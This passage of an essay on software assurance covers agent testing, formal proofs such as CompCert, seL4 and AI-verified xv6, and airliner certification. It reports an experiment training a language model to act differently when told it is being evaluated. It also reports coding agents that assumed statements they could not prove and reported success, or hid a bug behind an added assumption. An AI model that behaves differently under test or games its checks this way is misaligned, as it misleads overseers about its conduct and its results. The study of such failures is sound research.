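If the observations let the agent guess correctly 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%, I is about 0.005 and the limit is 10 percentage points. At 51%, I is about 0.0002 and the limit is two points. Making tests more realistic therefore lowers the limit by a measurable amount. But a two-point limit still means that an action that never occurs in tests could occur in 2% of real cases, which is a lot for a serious failure and far more than one in a billion. The tester also has to know how well the agent can guess, and a capable agent may notice signs that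 the tester has overlooked.

A simulation in the same paper shows how large the change can be when the signs are clear. Agents had to cross a grid with patches of lava and a bridge. Guardrails always lined the bridge in tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoided lava everywhere, and another took a risky short cut when there were few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

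Santos-Grueiro then built such an agent from a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with about 1,500 training examples. The model learned to output a label meaning "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and one meaning "comply" when told that it was in normal use. It output the intended label every time on new requests. The experiment shows that this behaviour is easy to train deliberately on an artificial task, but not that ordinary training produces it.

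The switch was also sensitive to wording. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements but kept their meaning, the model chose the intended label in only 16% of 2,880 cases. It produced neither label in two thirds of cases and refused in nearly all the rest, whichever setting the announcement described. Santos-Grueiro takes this as further evidence that results from a standard test don't carry over to slightly different conditions. It is at least as good an argument for varied tests, because a tester who had reworded the announcement would have noticed something wrong. But a more capable model might respond to the announcement's meaning instead of its wording, and rewording would then not reveal the problem.

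No theorem can settle how often widely used models notice that they are in a test, or the separate question of how much they change their behaviour as a result. A developer can get some evidence by running the same task with and without the suspected signs of a test and comparing the agent's behaviour. If the behaviour changes, the earlier test results are not a good guide to how the agent will behave in use. If it doesn't, the developer has ruled out only a dependence on those particular signs.

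### Testing an agent that varies

Santos-Grueiro does not dismiss behavioural tests, which find real faults and can put an upper bound on how often an agent misbehaves under the conditions of the test. A single bad action shows that the agent can misbehave, whatever caused it. Vaid's experiments were behavioural tests, and they found a serious problem by varying the team's record.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue for making this kind of variation routine. Two agents can reach the same success rate in very different ways, so they want testers to change an agent's surroundings systematically and study how its actions change. In their example from robotics, a simple controller that repeats a fixed rhythm can compete with one that has learned from experience on standard walking tasks. When the sensors become noisy, the learned controller gets much worse, while the simple one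 keeps working because it doesn't use them. Testers couldn't detect this difference from the success rate on the standard task.

Even when a test is unchanged, its results can vary by chance. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a testing tool that runs each scenario many times and returns one of three verdicts. The user sets a required success rate, and the tool calculates a confidence interval for the agent's true rate. The agent passes if the whole interval lies above the required rate and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

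For example, suppose an agent must succeed in at least 90% of runs. If it succeeds in 19 out of 20, its observed success rate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 76% to 99%, so the result is inconclusive. If it succeeds in 190 out of 200, the observed rate is the same, but the interval is about 91% to 97%, so the agent passes.

Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. At $5 to $15 for a complex run, checking 50 scenarios costs $25,000 to $75,000, and a team may want to repeat the check after every change.

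A sequential test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, saves runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a success rate of 90% has fallen to 80%. After each run, the tester calculates how much more likely the results so far would be at 80% than at 90%. This ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and each failure by 0.2/0.1, or 2. With the same two error rates as before, the tester concludes that the rate has fallen if the ratio reaches 18, and that it hasn't if the ratio drops to about 0.105. The tester can therefore stop if the first five runs all fail or the first twenty all succeed. In Bhardwaj's trials, which covered five models and three scenarios, sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%.

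The tool can also compare how an agent works, such as which tools it uses and how many steps it takes. Bhardwaj reports that this detected 86% of changes in behaviour in an experiment where pass-or-fail results detected none. The comparison shows that an agent has changed but not whether it has become worse, so somebody still has to look at what is different.

These methods suit common failures. A hundred runs without a failure support a failure rate below about 3%, which is useful for an agent that sorts customer complaints but not for one that could delete a company's records. All the runs also come from the tester's own scenarios, so the confidence interval doesn't account for interaction histories the tester left out or for any cues that let the agent recognise the test.

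Checking a random sample of the agent's real work avoids both problems, as long as the agent gets no sign of which jobs the checker will look at. The inputs then come from the true operational profile, and the agent has no separate test setting to recognise. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and using their forecasts to estimate how much longer the model can stay in use at low risk. The profile still changes as users find new tasks and agents accumulate memories, so the evidence goes out of date. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems by their main concern. They counted 105 on how agents behave in evaluations and only 14 on whether such evidence stays valid over time.

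## What a proof adds and leaves open: CompCert and seL4

A proof can cover every permitted input of a program, including those nobody will ever test. Dijkstra gave a short example in the *Notes*, a program that finds the remainder of a divided by d using only doubling, halving and subtraction. It accepts any whole numbers a ≥ 0 and d > 0.

```
r := a
dd := d
while dd ≤ r:
    dd := 2 * dd
while dd ≠ d:
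    dd := dd / 2
    if dd ≤ r:
        r := r - dd
```

With a = 100 and d = 7, the first loop keeps doubling dd from 7 until it reaches 112. The second loop halves dd back down to 7, subtracting 56, 28 and 14 from r along the way, which leaves r = 2.

The loops run a different number of times for different inputs, so nobody can follow every case separately. The proof gets round this with a loop invariant, a condition that is true before a loop starts and that each pass preserves. It must then still be true when the loop ends, however many passes there were. The second loop has two useful invariants:

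- r is at least 0 and less than dd.
- a − r is a multiple of d.

Both are true when the second loop starts, because r still equals a and the first loop stops only once dd is greater than r. Each pass keeps them true. After the program halves dd, r is less than 2dd. If r is at least dd, the program subtracts dd from r; otherwise r is already less than dd. In both cases, r is again at least 0 and less than dd. Since dd is always d times a power of two, the program only subtracts multiples of d, so a − r remains a multiple of d.

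The second loop stops when dd is back to d. At that point r is at least 0 and less than d, and a − r is a multiple of d, so r is the remainder. Both loops always stop, because repeated doubling must take dd past r and the same number of halvings brings it back to d. This argument covers every permitted a and d.

It is a lot of work for eight lines. Dijkstra admitted that the "pomp and length" of a similar proof infuriated him, and he didn't expect programmers to write one for every loop. He hoped they could prove a few general theorems about common kinds of loop and reuse them.

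### The midpoint of a billion elements

In this program dd can grow to almost 2a, so Dijkstra added that the proof relies on exact arithmetic for integers from 0 to 2a. A 32-bit computer doesn't always provide it. With a = 2,000,000,000 and d = 3, dd reaches 1,610,612,736, which is still less than r. If the arithmetic wraps round, the next doubling gives a negative number. Two more give 0, and the first loop then runs for ever.

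Programmers overlooked the same problem for decades in binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle item, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986), and also tested it. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that it had a bug in the line that finds the middle:

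`mid = (low + high) / 2`

Bentley argued that this line gives the average of the two positions, rounded down, which is true of ideal integers. But if the list has more than 2³⁰ items, or about a billion, `low + high` can exceed the largest 32-bit integer and wrap round to a negative number, so the program looks for an item at a negative position. Bloch had put the same bug into Java's standard library, where it went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke somebody's program. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids the large sum.

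Bloch concluded that programmers have to test a program as well as prove it correct. This is good advice, but tests had missed the bug too, since hardly anyone in the 1980s could have made a list long enough to trigger it. A proof about the machine's fixed-size integers would have been more useful. GNATprove, the tool that Philipp (2026) describes in *The Prover Is the Judge*, requires a proof that no calculation overflows, which would have been impossible for the faulty line.

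### CompCert and the random programs

Even a correct program can go wrong if the compiler translates it incorrectly into instructions for the processor. CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, comes with a proof. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the original work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq (then called Coq), a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof.

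CompCert's main theorem applies to any C program whose behaviour the language defines. If CompCert translates such a program without reporting an error, the translated program can do only what the original permits. The theorem doesn't guarantee that CompCert will succeed in translating the program, or that the original program is correct. It also relies on formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions, either of which could be wrong.

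Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran each version and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of operation for which the C standard allows any result, because two correct compilers could disagree on them.

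The Csmith team never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, although Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to worry that several compilers could make the same mistake and outvote a correct one. The team suspected that the wrong outputs differed because most of the bugs were in optimisation, and each compiler optimises its own internal version of the program.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing compilers with randomly generated programs, which led to reports of more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning. Adding the random programs to the existing tests for GCC and LLVM barely raised code coverage, so coverage would have been a poor guide to their value.

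CompCert had bugs too, but the wrong-code bugs (those that produce a wrong translation) were in two places. Six were in the front end, which reads the source code and which the proof did not then cover. One of these made the compiled program treat −1 as a huge positive number, so the test −1 ≤ 1 came out false. The other two came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on a 16-bit field in one instruction. CompCert tried to put −44,432 in that field, whose minimum is −32,768, and a later tool in the chain rejected the instruction.

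Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified middle end, which optimises the program, in about six years of processor time. It found such bugs in the middle end of every other compiler tested. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs partly by extending the proof to cover more of C's conversions between number types.

Six years of random tests can't show that CompCert's middle end has no bugs, and Csmith didn't generate some common features of C, such as floating-point numbers and recursion. CompCert also optimises less aggressively than GCC or LLVM, which gives it fewer opportunities for bugs. But Csmith exposed 11 wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM that appeared even with optimisation off. The proof is the most likely reason that the tests found no bugs in CompCert's middle end.

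### What seL4's developers proved

seL4 is a microkernel, a small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. Its developers described what each operation should do in an abstract specification, and proved in 2009 that everything the C code can do is something that specification permits. It follows that the verified code never writes past the end of a buffer or follows an invalid pointer, for any sequence of requests, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

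Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives these figures for the original project:

| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines |
| C code that the proof covers | 7,500 lines |
| Assembly code, which the proof does not cover | 600 lines |
| Proof, written by hand for the Isabelle proof assistant | 200,000 lines |
| Design, documentation, code and proof together | About 25 person-years |

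The proof has about 27 lines for every line of C it verifies. The 25 person-years include a good deal of new research and tool building, so a second kernel should take less work.

The developers of seL4 had tested the kernel before they finished the proof. Gerwin Klein and others reported in 2009 that proving the C code correct uncovered 160 bugs, of which testing, early use and automatic code analysis had found only 16. The proof was better at finding bugs in this case, but nobody knows how many more the team would have found by spending 20 person-years on tests.

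The 1,200 unverified lines of C start the kernel when the computer boots. The original proof assumed that this code, the assembly code, the compiler and the hardware were all correct. Later work extended the proof to the machine code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust the processor and prevent other devices from writing to the kernel's memory without permission. A processor fault like the Pentium's could make seL4 behave incorrectly even if the proof has no mistakes.

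### Bugs around the verified code

Pedro Fonseca and others at the University of Washington looked for such gaps in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems let several computers cooperate, for example to keep copies of the same data. In 2017, the team reported 16 bugs it had found by reading and testing the code.

Most of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system. In Verdi, for example, a crash while the program was replacing its saved state could lose data. The remaining bugs were in the specifications and the verification tools. One of the tools could report success when the prover it relied on had crashed. None of the bugs was in the protocols the computers use to cooperate, which the proofs mainly covered.

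All three systems were research prototypes, and a commercial team might write the connecting code more carefully. But every useful program has to communicate with other systems, which are usually at least partly unverified.

### Two objections to proving programs

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea of proving programs correct in 1979. They observed that mathematicians often publish faulty proofs, and come to trust a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, discussed it, simplified it and used the result elsewhere. They argued that nobody would do this for program proofs, which are very long and dull. They also expected specifications of real systems to be nearly as complicated as the systems themselves.

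Proof assistants largely answer the objection that program proofs are too dull for people to check. A computer checked every step of the proofs for CompCert and seL4, so people need to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses. They also have to trust the checking program, but it has many other users, so it gets some of the scrutiny that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wanted for proofs. Lipton's blog later carried the news about CompCert's middle end, in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

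The point about specifications is harder to answer. seL4's simplest specification has about 3,000 lines, roughly a third as many as the C code. A person can read that much, but a specification of that length could still contain mistakes.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988. He accepted that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is an abstract object. But he argued that nobody can prove that a running program will work, because it is a physical process, and only observation can show how a physical process will behave. Some computer scientists replied angrily that they had never claimed such a proof was possible, and that all engineers reason mathematically about models of physical things.

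Dijkstra had drawn much the same distinction in 1970, between the validity of a proof and the validity of an implementation. He thought that whoever builds the machine or compiler should supply the properties that the programmer's proof relies on. He had learned this from his own mistake when he helped to implement the language ALGOL 60 and let two numbers count as equal if they differed only in the last digit. Programmers could then no longer conclude from a = b and b = c that a = c, and he soon reversed the decision.

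Fetzer was right about physical machines, but that is a weak reason to avoid proofs. A proof reduces the question of whether a program works on every input to whether a list of assumptions is true. As Brucker argues, engineers can then check those assumptions by testing the real system. The tests won't produce certainty, but the assumptions usually concern a few components that many programs share, and people can test those much more thoroughly than any one program.

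### What AI has done to the cost

For most software, the strongest objection to proofs has been their cost, but this is changing quickly. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) lists earlier attempts to automate the work. In 2020, Proverbot9001 proved 19.4% of 501 theorems from CompCert, and in 2024 COPRA, which uses a language model, proved 48.3% of a subset of 118. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports up to 77.6% on a set of theorems from seL4. By October 2026, the tests in *RAIN* (2026) showed ordinary coding agents doing very well on a benchmark of software proofs. These percentages don't form a proper trend because the theorems differ. In all these cases, people had already decided what to prove, which is a large part of the job.

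In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude to verify a whole operating-system kernel. The kernel, xv6, is a small Unix-like system for teaching, with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The verification took 102 days. The proof covers the boot code, the assembly code and the compiled program, most of which the original seL4 proof did not cover. The xv6 proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for every line of code.

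If both researchers worked on nothing else, that is a little over half a person-year, compared with 25 for seL4. The comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should, since the researchers could build on decades of earlier research and their 102 days did not include writing xv6. They also had to do a lot themselves. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper, and the agents were poor at inventing the abstractions that keep a large proof manageable. But the agents made the proof much easier to keep up to date. Whenever the researchers changed and recompiled xv6, an agent repaired the proof within hours.

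One of their theorems is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. A system that prints nothing would also satisfy this theorem, so they ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it responds. They also tested their model of the hardware against an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, which is the kind of check that Fetzer's objection makes necessary.

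The work found 11 bugs in xv6 and its utilities, including one in the boot code. It also found a bug in the official model of the RISC-V processor, where one core could accidentally restore memory access that another had just withdrawn.

Philipp had agents write and verify security software in SPARK, a language designed for proofs. A junior developer had needed about six weeks to write a comparable program for one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, and prove that it had no run-time errors, such as overflows. With agents, the work took about six hours of supervision. Philipp estimates that agents reduce the human time needed by a factor of 20 to 40, but the estimate is based on a single comparison.

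The largest project so far turned existing fuzz tests into theorems. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove that compiled code doesn't crash on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs that size has more than 150 million digits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs for 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq and says the work revealed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

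The guarantees are narrower than the phrase "formally verified" may suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that they apply to 239 entry points and to a model of RISC-V and Linux. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but a library that returns the wrong answer can still satisfy the theorem. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

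### Testing what AI has proved

Testers have already found faults in AI-verified software, mostly outside the parts that the proofs covered. The best example is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents wrote in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Lean (2026) gives the main theorem, which is that decompressing compressed data returns the original data. (Two functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this, so somebody still has to check that the output is in zlib's format. The agents' version also passed zlib's test suite.)

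*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer used Claude to attack lean-zip. After 105 million fuzzing runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the application's own code, but it did find two faults. One was in the archive reader, which nobody had verified. The reader didn't check the size stated in a file, so a 156-byte file could make the program request an impossible amount of memory and crash.

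The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program then tried to read a vast amount of data into 23 bytes. Bentley's binary search had essentially the same mistake. Every proof about a running Lean program rests on the assumption that the runtime is correct.

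Philipp's tests also found faults of another kind, in properties that the proofs did not cover. In a program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections, the agent had swapped two fields when calculating the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because nobody had stated how the keys should be calculated. When the program was connected to OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program written by other people, the connection appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the agent's program would presumably have communicated without error, because both would have made the same mistake. In FrodoKEM, one routine was correct only for the smallest version of the scheme, and standard test cases for the larger versions exposed the error.

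Proof checkers have also had bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function for cutting up text that gave a different result when compiled than its logical definition did. From that contradiction, the security company could "prove" anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. This works only with an option that makes the proof rely on the compiler, and users can detect that reliance by having Lean list the proof's assumptions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) therefore recommends some tests before trusting AI-generated Lean code, and notes that in many cases nobody has yet done them systematically.

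In August 2026, Lean's developers repaired faults in the central program that checks proofs. Users can now recheck a proof with several independent checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them and proved that it can't accept a proof of a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. The original checker verified that result, so the argument is partly circular, but a false theorem would now usually have to get past several different programs.

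Extra checkers don't help if the theorem is the wrong one, and agents sometimes make a proof easier by changing what they have to prove. One of Philipp's agents had the prover assume the statements it couldn't prove, then reported success. An agent working on xv6 added an assumption that hid a real bug it had not noticed. Near the end of that project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent whether everything was finished, and learned that their theorem about surviving power cuts was worthless. It assumed that the computer always restarts with a brand-new disk, instead of the disk as the power cut left it. The agents had noted this assumption in a long list of details that neither researcher had read in full.

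## Tests combined with evidence about the design: airliner certification

Manufacturers can't test an airliner's flight-control software for billions of hours, and a proof covers only what somebody has thought to state. Regulators therefore combine tests with evidence about how engineers developed the software and how the rest of the aircraft responds if the software fails.

### From an elevator command to a software level

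On a fly-by-wire airliner, computers send commands to the elevators, the hinged tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose. Early in the design, engineers work out what would happen if each function stopped working or did the wrong thing. Rushby (2011) notes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that doing the wrong thing is often more serious than doing nothing. A hard nose-down command near the ground could destroy the aircraft, so engineers class it as catastrophic.

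No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, and the probability of each such condition must be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, explains the number. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to be no worse, so they allowed one accident caused by systems per ten million hours. They then assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic conditions, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

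Rushby shows that a limit of 10⁻⁹ fits the official aim of no such failure in the life of an aircraft type if the fleet has 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. But manufacturers now build thousands of some types. If 5,000 aircraft each flew that many hours, and all hundred conditions occurred at the permitted rate, there would be about 50 catastrophic failures. Real aircraft evidently fail much less often than the limit allows.

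The limit applies to the wrong elevator command, whatever its cause. Engineers can use the failure rates of hardware parts to estimate how likely worn-out hardware is to cause one, but regulators set no failure rate for the software. EASA's reason, much like Dijkstra's, is that exhaustively testing a complex system may be impossible because nobody can determine all its states, or impractical because it would take too many tests.

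Regulators accept development assurance instead. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) defines this as planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected development errors. The more severe the possible failure, the more work they have to do. For software, most makers follow a document called DO-178C, which sets objectives for each level:

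| Worst result of a failure | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, perhaps a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |

The last column comes from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software. Two lower levels, D and E, cover software whose failure would have little or no effect on safety.

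### What Level A requires

Engineers refine high-level requirements for the software into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. They must also keep records that link each requirement to its code and tests. A reviewer can then trace any line of code to the requirement behind it, and any requirement to the evidence that the program meets it.

Suppose a low-level requirement limits the elevator to 10 degrees when the aircraft flies faster than 300 knots. Testers write tests from this requirement rather than from the code. They might ask for 15 degrees at 320 knots and check that the program commands only 10. They also test abnormal inputs, such as a negative speed from a broken sensor. At Level A, somebody other than the author must do many of the checks.

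The testers measure coverage only after that. At Level A they need full MC/DC, which means showing that each condition can change a decision by itself. If the tests miss a branch, the engineers have to find out why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the programmer may have added code that wasn't required. Rushby points out that the requirements therefore have to be about as detailed as the code, because otherwise tests based on them would miss many branches.

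This use of coverage is better than treating it as a score, which Inozemtseva and Holmes warned against. Coverage still can't reveal a missing check if the requirements also omit it, as with the slice number in FFmpeg.

DO-178C also allows for exhaustive input testing, the exception to Dijkstra's "never". The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide from the American regulator, lists it among the alternative methods. It could work for a component as small as the absolute-value function.

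### Airbus replaces some tests with proofs

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that aircraft projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets makers replace some tests with proofs or other mathematical analysis.

Airbus had started earlier, with special permission from the regulators. Military Embedded Systems reports that the company used a proof tool called Caveat on the A380 in 2002, in place of unit tests, which check one function of a program at a time. Airbus later did the same for parts of the software on the A350 and the A400M military transport.

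An engineer first writes each low-level requirement as a contract. The contract for the elevator limit might require a result between −10 and 10 degrees for any speed above 300 knots and any request from the pilot. An engineer then writes the function in C, and the tool tries to prove that the function meets the contract for every permitted input. People examine whatever the tool can't prove.

Coverage has no meaning for a proof, since nothing runs. DO-333 replaces it with four checks:

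1. The engineers have proved every requirement and justified every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
2. The requirements specify an output for every permitted input. For example, a contract that covers speeds above and below 300 knots but not exactly 300 would fail this check.
3. Each output depends only on the inputs that the design says it should.
4. The program contains no code that serves no requirement. Somebody has to check this by review, because automatic tools can't find all such code.

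The second check finds gaps in existing requirements, but Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods can't detect every requirement that somebody forgot to write.

Airbus still tests a good deal. The proofs concern the C code, so its engineers also examine what the compiler produced. The high-level requirements are in ordinary language, so engineers test whether the assembled program meets them, including how it behaves on the real hardware and how long it takes. Even with this extra work, unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can easily repeat the proofs after a change. (Moy works for a company that sells proof tools, and another co-author works for Airbus.)

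Dassault, which makes business jets, tried proofs on flight-control programs of about 50,000 lines. It wanted to know whether abnormal inputs could break a few hundred conditions that the programs rely on. An automatic analysis of the values each variable can take proved about 85% of the conditions, and other proof tools handled the rest. Dassault had previously relied on engineers' reasoning because tests were costly and inconclusive. It therefore could not say how much testing the proofs had saved.

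### More than one computer

Even a perfect program stops working if its computer loses power. Identical spare computers solve that problem, but they all contain the same bugs, so aircraft makers also vary the design from one computer to another.

On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, two types of computer can control the elevators. Different companies built them, with different processors and software. Each computer has one channel that calculates the command and another that checks it. If the channels disagree by too much for too long, the computer disconnects itself and another computer takes over. After enough failures, the aircraft switches to a simpler mode in which the elevators just follow the pilot's stick. If all the computers fail, the pilots can still raise or lower the nose with a hand wheel.

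Boeing took a different approach on the 777, whose three main flight computers each contain three different processors. The processors run the same source program, translated by different compilers. This protects against a compiler bug or a faulty processor like the Pentium, but not against a mistake in the source program.

EASA lets makers take such independence into account when they choose development assurance levels, but it is hard to show that the parts are independent. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) warns that a shared sensor or an error in the requirements can make several systems fail at once. Knight and Leveson's students made similar mistakes even when they worked separately.

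Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, describe a pairing that avoids part of this problem. They consider only whether the computers finish each calculation in time. Channel A runs the complete software, and engineers measure how often it is late. Channel B runs only the essential tasks, simply enough that analysis may show it is never late. As in Littlewood's example of a complex system with a simple backup, an assessor can multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B's timing has any fault, if the doubts about A and B are independent. Burns and Littlewood argue that these doubts are independent for timing because engineers assess the two channels by such different methods.

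If A is late once in 100,000 hours, then to claim one failure in a billion hours for the pair, the assessor must still be 99.99% sure that B has no timing fault. It is hard to see what evidence could justify that confidence. The aircraft can also crash when both channels meet their deadline, if the engineers chose a deadline that is too late for stable flight.

### The service record

Airliner software has an excellent safety record. Rushby wrote in about 2012 that nobody had blamed a software error for any crash in passenger service, and that software had prevented many crashes. Half of all aviation deaths used to occur when pilots mistakenly flew working aircraft into the ground, but warning systems that depend on software have largely ended such accidents.

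One of the serious incidents occurred in October 2008, when a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice during a flight to Perth, injuring more than a hundred people. Australian investigators found that one of its three air-data units had sent brief false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. The flight-control software was supposed to ignore such a spike by keeping the previous value for 1.2 seconds, but if another spike arrived just as that time ran out, the software accepted it. The main flight-control computer then moved the elevators to push the nose down.

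The investigators knew of only this one case in 28 million hours of flying by the A330 and the similar A340. That rate is below the limit for a hazardous condition but about 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one, although a single event gives only a rough estimate. Testers would have had little chance of producing this sequence of inputs by accident.

The record also can't show that software meets the 10⁻⁹ limit, which would take three billion failure-free hours. It's also unclear how much DO-178C and its predecessors contributed to the record. Rushby suggests several other reasons for it. Investigators study every accident, new generations of aircraft come only every 10 or 20 years, and the few companies that make the systems have long experience. Engineers employed by the manufacturers do much of the FAA's oversight. This creates a conflict of interest, but they may know the systems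 better than an outsider would. A company that followed the same objectives without the same long experience might do much worse.

### Does more checking mean fewer failures?

The permitted probability of failure is a hundred times lower at Level A than at Level B, but Level A adds only two objectives, MC/DC and the verification of any compiled code that engineers can't trace to the source code. Level A also requires more independent checking. It is far from obvious that these additions make failures a hundred times rarer.

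Rushby calls the general problem a conundrum because the objectives concern whether the software is correct, while the limits concern how often it fails. DO-178C doesn't explain how the two are connected. Michael Holloway of NASA later tried to write out the standard's unstated argument in full so that people could examine it.

There is little direct evidence on the question. In 2003 Andy German of the British company QinetiQ reported on static analysis of aircraft software, which examines the code without running it. He found no significant difference between Level A and Level B software in how often the analysis revealed safety-critical anomalies. This is a reason to doubt that the levels correspond to failure rates, but it doesn't show that the two levels are equally reliable, because many anomalies may never cause a failure.

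One reply is that the levels were never meant to be failure rates. Regulators and manufacturers argued about this when EASA proposed making confidence in the development process a safety objective. According to EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), Airbus rejected the idea, and Boeing warned that readers might infer a relationship between a level and a probability of failure. EASA agreed with Boeing's comment and dropped the proposal. But it also told Airbus that, for development errors, "extremely improbable" translates into the confidence that Level A provides, so in practice the level replaces a probability that nobody can measure.

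This can cause trouble when engineers calculate the risk for a whole system. Derek Jones (2024) objected on a mailing list that if they enter a software failure rate of zero, "software can never be considered a cause of failure". Accident investigators can reject that figure, as the Qantas case shows, but designers who accept it may overlook the need for a backup.

Littlewood, Rushby and others offer a better answer. They call software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long people use it. This is stricter than correctness, because a program can meet its written requirements even when those requirements are wrong. More reviews, tests and proofs should make the software more likely to be perfect, and an assessor can use that probability to estimate the chance of failure. This explains why evidence of correctness is relevant to reliability. But nobody seems to have measured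 how much more likely Level A software is to be perfect than Level B software.

Industrial safety has the same difficulty, even though its main standard, IEC 61508, sets numerical failure limits for each level. For a safety function that operates continuously, the strictest level, SIL 4, permits between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Each lower level permits ten times as many. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 4 permits failure on between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 demands.

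These targets apply to the whole safety function. For new software, the standard mostly recommends development and testing techniques for each level, much as DO-178C sets objectives. Under an annex, engineers can also use the rule of three to argue from past use, but Ladkin and Littlewood's doubts about such records apply to this argument too.

### The 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Both had a flight-control function called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS turned the tail's horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

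The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Indonesia's investigators reported in 2019 that this design had met all the certification requirements. It met them because Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. The assumption was consistent with industry guidelines, but the investigators concluded that it was wrong. They also found other causes, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor and mistakes by the crew.

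The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited a design in which one bad sensor could activate MCAS. Boeing had tested the failure in a simulator only by making the stabiliser move. It had not simulated a false sensor reading, which also sets off several alarms and makes it harder for the pilots to see what is wrong.

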